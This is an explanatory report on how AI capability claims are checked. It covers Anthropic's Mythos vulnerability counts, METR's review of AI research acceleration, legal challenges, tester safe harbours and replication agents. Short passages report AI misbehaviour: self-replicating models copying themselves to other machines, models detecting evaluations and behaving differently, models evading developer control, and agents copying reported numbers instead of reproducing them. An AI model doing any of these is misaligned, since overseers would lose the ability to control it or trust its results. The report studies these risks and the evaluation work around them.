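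An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny, would try to fix mistakes promptly and would withdraw papers it could not repair, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). OpenAI had attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. Journals took years to do the same for the disputed Majorana papers, although a company that posts its own preprints can withdraw them without anyone's agreement.

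Checking for novelty is much slower. In August, specialists took several days to trace the sources of two results. If each of the 372 problems in the October release took a week, one expert would need more than seven years to check them all. OpenAI can reduce wrong proofs by supplying more Lean code, but that would not shorten the search for earlier papers. By publishing first, the company leaves much of this work to others, who are mostly unpaid.

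The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which campaigns to protect mathematics from AI, protested on 7 October. AHM (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and wrote that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It also accused OpenAI of claiming its legitimacy from an advisory group on mathematics and AI while ignoring the group. According to AHM, the group had opened its first statement by advising companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

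AHM protested how OpenAI publishes but did not rebut any result, since it identified no false theorem or missing citation. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and Tao reposted its statement. A boycott would deny OpenAI the endorsements it sought in May. It would also remove the outside experts most likely to recognise a borrowed argument before the company announces it as new.

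## Claims about AI models that few outsiders could test

OpenAI did not release the model behind its 722 manuscripts, but mathematicians could still check the proofs. Outsiders have much less to work with when a company makes a claim about an unreleased model's abilities or keeps the supporting data secret. They cannot rerun the test, but they can question the company's reasoning, compare its figures with public records or try a different model.

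The secrecy may be justified, since details of an unfixed software flaw help attackers and details of a training method help competitors. But readers then have to trust the company or the few outsiders it gives access to. Anthropic made several such claims in 2026, about a model that finds software flaws, small models that replicate themselves, and the speed of its own research.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

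In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most cybersecurity experts at finding flaws in software, according to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026). The company said a preview version had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic offered the preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

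Most of the early evidence came from Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a total of more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Techzine reported that one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team also said that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. None of the other evidence came as close to comparing the model with experts, but a false-alarm rate doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

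The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, provided more independent evidence. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. That is a strong result, although attacking a practice network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in real software.

Sceptics had no access to the model, so they questioned Anthropic's motives and the amount of evidence. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI accepted that Anthropic's caution might be justified but said the limited release had "elements of a publicity stunt". It added that a company with the best model loses little by delaying its release and gains attention. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, was surprised by how little evidence Anthropic offered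 and began tracking the results himself.

Critics could also have run other models on the same software. If a widely available model found the same flaws, keeping Mythos from the public would protect less than Anthropic suggested. The test could mislead, though, if critics showed the model only the few lines containing a known flaw, because finding those lines is most of the search. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 was poorly suited to this test because of its cybersecurity safeguards.

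KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) gives figures from another AI-assisted search, run by the German site itself. The site had reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and developers had fixed 80% of them. It attributes these results more to careful checking before each report than to the choice of model. The results support Garrity's view that AI's usefulness in finding flaws goes well beyond any single model, but they don't show how other models compare with Mythos.

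### Counting the flaws

Anthropic began publishing a ledger of its open-source findings in May, which gave critics something to check. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic then did not update the ledger until about the start of September. His next count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), used the figures for 2 November. Anthropic reported 37,966 findings in total. The ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 217 marked as fixed, about 1,650 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

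Garrity called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure". But most of the 37,966 findings were candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed, and open-source maintainers cannot fix a flaw before they hear about it. KIberblick compared his count with Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 flaws that they had since patched, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on which figures one uses.

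| Fixed flaws | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | All 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,087 reports to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629 patched by maintainers | 5,087 reports to maintainers | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what had happened to the reports, though it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Maintainers had not yet patched seven out of eight reported flaws, but many of the reports were recent. More than 60% of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September.

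Press coverage added to the confusion. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that maintainers had received almost 13% of the 5,276 findings that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They had received 4,866, which is 92% of those findings and 13% of all 37,966.

Garrity had a stronger case when he questioned Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms judged valid. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. The rate had been 91.4% in late August, and new reviews alone cannot explain the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the underlying numbers. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed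 findings grew by 1,368 but the number judged valid grew by 1,433. Either the reviewers changed their minds about at least 65 earlier findings or Anthropic changed how it counts.

### What maintainers saw

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, could judge Anthropic's reports without access to Mythos because he knew the code. In May he spent hours checking five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos and accepted only one, which was of low severity. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. The curl project had published 34 of them and had yet to assess nine of those. It rejected 19 of the other 25 (76%) and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

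Curl is only one project, and its rejections don't necessarily contradict the 94.2% rate. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, and nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports had already gone out at maintainers' request. VulnCheck links curl's 34 reports to this scanner, so outside firms may never have checked them. Anthropic described human review as the step that limits its work, and the scanner moves much of that review to maintainers, who can decline it. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it had received so many reports from all sources.

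Anthropic's headline figures also depend on its own severity ratings. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers consider its ratings inflated. Only 20% of the bugs in Cloudflare's results had high or critical severity. A figure such as "ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" could therefore shrink considerably if maintainers did the rating.

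VulnCheck has an interest in this dispute because it sells vulnerability data, and it ended its report with an advertisement for its products. But it took most of its figures from public records, so others could check them, as KIberblick did.

### Which criticisms held up

AI has proved useful for finding bugs, despite earlier suspicions that this was mostly hype. Even Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding flaws, and some of the findings clearly mattered to developers. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that in October Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers.

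Mythos's contribution to the year's total of recorded flaws is much less clear. By 9 November, Garrity had found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. They made up about 0.5% of the 93,450 entries published so far that year. The true share is probably higher, since partners don't have to credit Anthropic for flaws they find with its model, but outsiders can't tell how much higher.

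Garrity also pointed out that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%, and took this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings of danger. The evidence is weak, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if Glasswing had worked as intended and developers had fixed them in time.

Critics were right that Anthropic had published little evidence for its comparison with human experts. The ledger still does not include results from experts who searched the same code for the same length of time. More people can now run such a test because Anthropic widened access in October and created three tiers of users, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

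### The warning about self-replicating models

In October 2026 Anthropic also warned about small AI models that can replicate themselves by copying themselves to other computers and running there. One objection was that the experiments behind the warning were simplified. Showing that a model can carry out the necessary steps in a simplified experiment is a reasonable basis for a warning, but it doesn't establish how far copies would spread across real networks, where security software may block them and owners may notice and delete them.

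Anyone can object to the simplifications without running a model, but measuring how much they matter would require a more realistic experiment. A company cannot safely publish full instructions for such an experiment, so outsiders would probably have to repeat it in private, on isolated machines.

### A risk report that said too little

The critics of Mythos thought Anthropic had exaggerated, but when the evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data later in 2026, it found that Anthropic had told the public too little about how quickly its research was speeding up.

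Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

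METR read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of its figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

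Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, especially since the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic left out the uncertainty, which was the most important information for anyone watching the threshold.

Outsiders had little chance of noticing this. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, had tried to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

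Even if he was right, it didn't contradict the August report, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a simple model in which labour L and computing power C matter equally:

research output = √(L × C)

If C stays the same, doubling L raises output only by a factor of about 1.4 (√2), so doubling output takes four times the labour. Cotra also accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and for the other inputs to a model's abilities, and estimates that AI must make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace.

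### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

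Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's preferred analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, so the public evidence alone is consistent with progress having barely sped up or having become almost three times as fast.

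METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the information METR found most useful, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who had not seen the full version, noted that the redacted parts included the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

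Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as they had to trust Anthropic in August. METR has less to gain from the answer, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It has also criticised Anthropic's evidence even when it agreed with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) accepted that an earlier model posed very little risk of this kind but found Anthropic's case inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

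The terms of access have improved a little. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. In November, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

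### Why understatement is easy to miss

When a company exaggerates a product's abilities, its rivals have a reason to investigate and its customers can test the product. If Anthropic understated its internal research, competitors would have little to gain from proving that it was further ahead than it admitted, and customers would have no product to test. Understatement can nevertheless matter more to the public than exaggeration, because a company that understates its progress may delay its own safety measures and leave governments less time to respond.

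AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress. Rapid progress appeals to investors, but admitting to having crossed a safety threshold can bring new obligations and calls to slow down. Anthropic faced both pressures that autumn as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

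## Formal ways to challenge a capability claim

METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to show it. A formal challenge is a procedure for disputing a claim under set rules that require the company to answer or supply evidence, so it would depend less on the company's goodwill. Journals, government agencies, courts and outside testers offer procedures that partly fit this description, though in several of them the company can decline to take part.

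### Comments in journals

A critic can send a journal a comment on a paper it has published, if the journal accepts comments. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 330 leading journals and found that 207 of them (63%) did. They typically allowed comments of up to 1,000 words, submitted within 12 weeks of publication. The strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks. Of 2,066 articles published in 2018 by journals that accept comments, only 39 (1.9%) had received one.

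Editors decide whether to publish a comment, often after peer review, and usually invite the authors to reply. The same survey found 58 comments on the sampled articles and 44 replies. In 41 of the replies, the authors maintained that their conclusions were unchanged. Some of them were surely correct, but editors don't have to decide who is right, so readers have to work it out themselves.

Henry Legg's dispute with Microsoft shows how slow a formal comment can be. *Nature* took almost 15 months to publish his comment on the Majorana 1 paper, which appeared with Microsoft's reply on 24 June 2026, according to PostQuantum, a website about quantum security. Microsoft's team had already answered his preprints in April 2025, in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (Aghaee, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), so anyone following the preprints had seen both sides about 14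 months earlier. Microsoft corrected its code and posted new maps of where its devices had passed the test. But a comment gives the critic no right to more data, so Legg had to rely on what Microsoft had already released.

Some journals also restrict the evidence. BMC Agriculture asks critics writing *Matters Arising* to rely on what was known when the original paper appeared. Under that rule, a comment on Google's 2019 paper could not have cited the 2021 simulation of Sycamore that disproved the paper's 10,000-year estimate. The rule is fair to authors, who cannot cite methods that don't exist yet, but it suits complaints about careless work better than complaints that a claim later proved false.

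### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. Either side can propose one, but the other can decline. The two sides share the data and publish the outcome. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for such projects, adds a neutral mediator to resolve disputes over procedure.

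Neuroscientists used this method to compare two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how closely the parts of a system work together, and its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Leading supporters of both theories co-authored Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*.

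The results appeared more than two years later in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The team had recorded brain activity in 256 people. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. The team didn't find one, although the same areas had responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity at the back of the cortex, which the team didn't find either. The team declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation.

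Agreeing on the test did not end the argument, but neither side could easily dismiss the experiment as irrelevant. Such dismissals have stalled many disputes over company claims. Google and the UCSD team, for example, still disagree about how much computing power a fair test of AlphaChip needs. The closest thing to an adversarial collaboration in these disputes is the blind test that Kalai's group proposed and Google accepted for future quantum experiments. The Quantum Advantage Tracker avoids some of the negotiation by having both sides work on the same published problem.

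Two years is too long for AI, because a company would have replaced the model before the results came out. A benchmark test can be much quicker, but the company still has to agree to one. If customers already believe its claim, it has much to lose from a test and little to gain.

### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA, the US military research agency that funded IBM's brain-inspired chips, started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines a useful quantum computer as one whose computing is worth more than it costs. "Our opening position is skepticism," said Joe Altepeter, who led the programme, in DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024). He told Breaking Defense that his reviewers would "do our best to disprove anybody who steps through our door". They would start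 by assuming that a company's plan would fail, then check its evidence with their own analysis.

Only a company can put its own plan forward. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out the procedure for new entrants. A company first sends a short summary. If DARPA invites it to continue, it submits a full proposal, presents its plan for an hour and answers questions for two more. Those it selects then go through up to three stages:

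| Stage | Expected length | What the company must supply | Maximum funding | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | A design for the whole computer | $1 million | 2 |
| B | About 12 months | A development plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
| C | About 36 months, varying by company | Components and prototypes for government testing | $300 million | 6 |

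In the first stage, the government team also presents its understanding of the design to the company, so the company can correct any misunderstanding before the reviewers reach a conclusion. AlphaChip's critics had no comparable step, and argued with Google for years about whether they had tested the right method.

In April 2025 DARPA chose nearly 20 companies for the first stage, and 11 had reached the second by November (DARPA, 2025). On 7 October 2026 the agency moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to the final stage (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached it through an earlier pilot programme. Google, whose random-circuit experiments started much of the argument about quantum computing claims, was still in the first stage.

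DARPA has become more optimistic since 2024 and now considers it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful quantum computer by 2033. This is notable because its reviewers set out to find reasons for failure. But the forecast is about the field as a whole, and DARPA has not yet finished testing any of the six designs in the final stage.

The public also sees very little of the evidence. DARPA keeps proposals confidential, lets companies mark material as proprietary, and reports its findings mainly to other parts of the government. A company missing from its public list has not necessarily failed, because the list also leaves out companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for a contract for the next. This secrecy probably makes companies willing to show their unpublished results, but it also lets them cite the programme in support of claims it has not publicly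 endorsed.

When Legg's comment appeared in June 2026, Microsoft's Chetan Nayak replied that DARPA had admitted the company to the final stage of its programme after experts examined both its public and its proprietary results. Marin Ivezic objected in PostQuantum's *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* that admission only means the design is worth testing. Ivezic runs a quantum consultancy, but his point is supported by the programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, who called the final stage the point "where we begin moving from plans to proof". DARPA's experts may have seen better evidence for Majorana modes than Microsoft has published, but outsiders can't tell, so the company's place in the programme does not answer Legg's criticism.

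Ivezic also points out that the pilot was meant to find underexplored approaches, which favoured companies with less public evidence. The pilot dropped Atom Computing even though its 1,180-qubit quantum processor was one of the largest of the time. The company later applied to the main programme and has now reached the final stage, so an early rejection is not a reliable sign that a design won't work.

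This process is expensive for companies, because DARPA will pay no more than half of their annual development costs in the final stage. That favours large firms and those with rich investors. DARPA has also promised to become a "strong advocate" within the government for any approach that convinces it. It may then find it awkward to announce that a design it has funded, tested and promoted has failed.

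### Which laws cover capability claims

Regulators and courts can force a company to produce evidence, which journals and critics cannot. US law has several procedures that might apply to a capability claim:

| Procedure | Who can start it | What the company must supply | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case | The FTC, though anyone can complain to it | Evidence for the claim and internal documents | The commissioners or a court | An order to stop, sometimes with payments |
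| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case | The SEC; investors can bring their own lawsuits | Documents and testimony | The commissioners or a court | Fines and other penalties |
| National Advertising Division (NAD) review | A competitor or other challenger, or NAD itself | Evidence for the claim, if it takes part | NAD's lawyers, with an appeal panel | A recommendation to change the advertisement |
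| Lanham Act lawsuit | A business that the advertisement has harmed | Documents relevant to the case | A judge or jury | A ban on the claim, or damages |
| Case under California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Published safety documents, and evidence in the lawsuit | A court | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The FTC's rules against deceptive advertising fit capability claims best, because they require a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without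 testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Both were small companies making claims that were simple to test. A misleading benchmark chart from a large AI company would be a harder case, since the FTC would have to show that the chart was likely to affect customers' decisions and that it misled them despite a footnote describing the conditions. The agency has limited staff, and critics cannot require it to open a case.

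The SEC has brought "AI washing" cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI to clients or investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total. Delphia had falsely said that its AI made predictions from clients' data, a claim about whether a system existed rather than how well it worked. The January 2025 case against Presto Automation was closer to a dispute over capability, because Presto had said that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders when most orders still needed human help.

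Company records could settle those facts, but they would be much less useful in the dispute over AlphaChip, where specialists disagree about which comparison is fair. Securities law still applies to what the companies in these disputes tell investors. D-Wave, for instance, filed its defence of its supremacy claim with the SEC. The law forbids D-Wave from misleading investors, but it does not make the SEC a judge of which tensor network should count as the best classical method.

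Competitors can complain to NAD, an advertising industry body, for a fee. Ordinary cases take months, but a fast procedure limited to simple questions takes about 20 business days. The advertiser can show NAD confidential evidence without giving all of it to the competitor, which partly solves the problem of trade secrets. In June 2025 NAD reviewed Microsoft's claims that its Copilot assistant made workers more productive. Most users in a Microsoft survey said they were more productive, but NAD concluded that this showed what users believed, not a measured gain. Companies can ignore NAD's recommendations, but NAD may then refer the case to the FTC.

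The Lanham Act lets a business sue over a rival's false advertising. Legg, Kalai and most other academic critics could not use it, because they have no sales to lose. A lawsuit can also be very slow. POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its juice label in 2008, won the right to sue at the Supreme Court in 2014, and lost before a jury in 2016. An AI model would have many successors by the end of a case that long. A wealthy company could also sue to make a smaller rival spend money on lawyers, regardless of the merits of the case.

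Courts have been reluctant to judge scientific disputes under false advertising law. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a company that made a drug for premature babies sued a competitor over a journal article reporting better results for the competitor's drug. A federal appeals court ruled that a scientific article's conclusions about an unsettled question were not grounds for such a claim. The ruling makes it hard to sue over a company's paper but also protects a rival who publishes a scientific rebuttal. A press release has less protection if it goes beyond the paper, as Microsoft's did in 2025.

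California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the narrowest of these laws. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control. The law would not cover an inflated mathematics score, but it probably would cover a false statement that a model cannot help make such weapons.

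SB 53 is nevertheless the only one of the five aimed at companies that understate a danger. It might cover a risk report like the one METR criticised, if the speed of AI research affects how the company manages catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect Anthropic's statements. Critics also cannot sue under the ban. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was about whether the company had kept a promise, which SB 53 also covers, not about what the model could do.

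### Guaranteed access for outside testers

A government tester can check a capability claim without any of these legal procedures if it can obtain the model. In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did less well on questions CAISI had chosen in advance and kept private, according to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). This is good evidence that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks made the model look stronger than it was, although different private questions might have given a smaller gap.

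For most other leading models, testers need the company's permission for any access beyond what ordinary customers get. Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart in May 2026 to have its models tested for risks to national security and public safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that such tests are of limited use while companies don't have to act on the results. The evaluation group Apollo Research has called for outside testers to have access to the models' internals, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

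Independent researchers have less protection than invited testers. Many companies' terms of service prohibit the prompts that safety tests require, so a researcher may lose an account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two commitments to remove these risks. A company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who report dangerous flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies would not choose only friendly testers. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

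Companies and governments have adopted parts of it:

- The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to the full proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.
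- SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any, and it protects certain employees who report dangers but not outside researchers.
- In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harms.
- HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies can choose whether to adopt it.

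These measures are mostly about safety. A researcher who only wants to repeat a mathematics benchmark seldom risks a lawsuit. The bigger obstacle is usually the cost of running the model or not knowing which settings the company used. A safe harbour would not have helped researchers find out why OpenAI's released o3 scored lower than its December version, because the earlier model was never available to test.

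Companies have reasons to resist a general right of access. Free testing uses expensive computing power, and someone posing as a researcher might look for ways to misuse a model. A rival could use the access to copy the model's abilities. Independent approval of applicants would reduce these dangers but might take longer than the weeks in which a new model attracts most attention. If companies approve the applicants themselves, they can favour testers who are unlikely to embarrass them.

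### Do AI agents make replication cheaper?

AI agents could help check claims, a task that Allison and colleagues found time-consuming. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers presented at a major conference in 2025. Before the tests began, the researchers set the result to reproduce, how closely the agent had to match it, and how many hours it could use a GPU. They chose the least computationally demanding experiment that supported each paper's main claim, so a successful reproduction did not confirm every number in the paper.

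| What the paper's researchers had released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data but no code | Write the program from the paper's description | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The most common mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Computing cost was not the main obstacle. No paper's budget exceeded 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, which would cost $192 at the team's rate of $2 an hour, not counting the cost of running the agent. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

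None of the agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best available ones would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues also report that recent models have almost mastered an older benchmark in which an agent only has to rerun code that is known to work. But agents still seem far behind people when there is no code. An earlier human-led project reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, though the comparison is rough because the papers were different.

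If an agent often fails to reproduce sound results, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a result is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 published results are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others. It will reproduce about 37 results and fail on 63, of which only ten are wrong. A failure raises the chance that a result is wrong from 10% to only 16%. A success is much stronger evidence that a result is sound, provided the agent did not copy the number from the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had a second AI model trace each number to the run that produced it and score copied numbers as zero. People graded the same attempts without seeing the model's scores and mostly agreed with it.

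Agents replicate research better when they are trained specifically for it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Faraday to direct OpenAI's coding agent. Each task was to reproduce one figure from a paper within an hour, using a seventh of a GPU. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The researchers work for the company that built Faraday, and another AI model did most of the grading, though human experts broadly agreed with its rankings.

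An hour is often too short for the original experiment, so Faraday was allowed to run a smaller version. A smaller version can show whether a method works in principle, but a company's headline number usually depends on the full scale. Checking the replications also costs money. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 per task to rank a few attempts, about the maximum GPU cost of an entire attempt in RECLAIM.

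Agents make replication much easier when a company has released its code and model, but they help less when it has released only a description. They cannot replicate claims about a model that nobody outside the company can use. A rival could also use agents to harass a company by producing hundreds of doubtful "failed replications" for it to answer, much as automated bug reports have overwhelmed the maintainers of curl. The organisers of a 2026 challenge for agents that reproduce papers guarded against this by rechecking every result that an agent claimed to have disproved.
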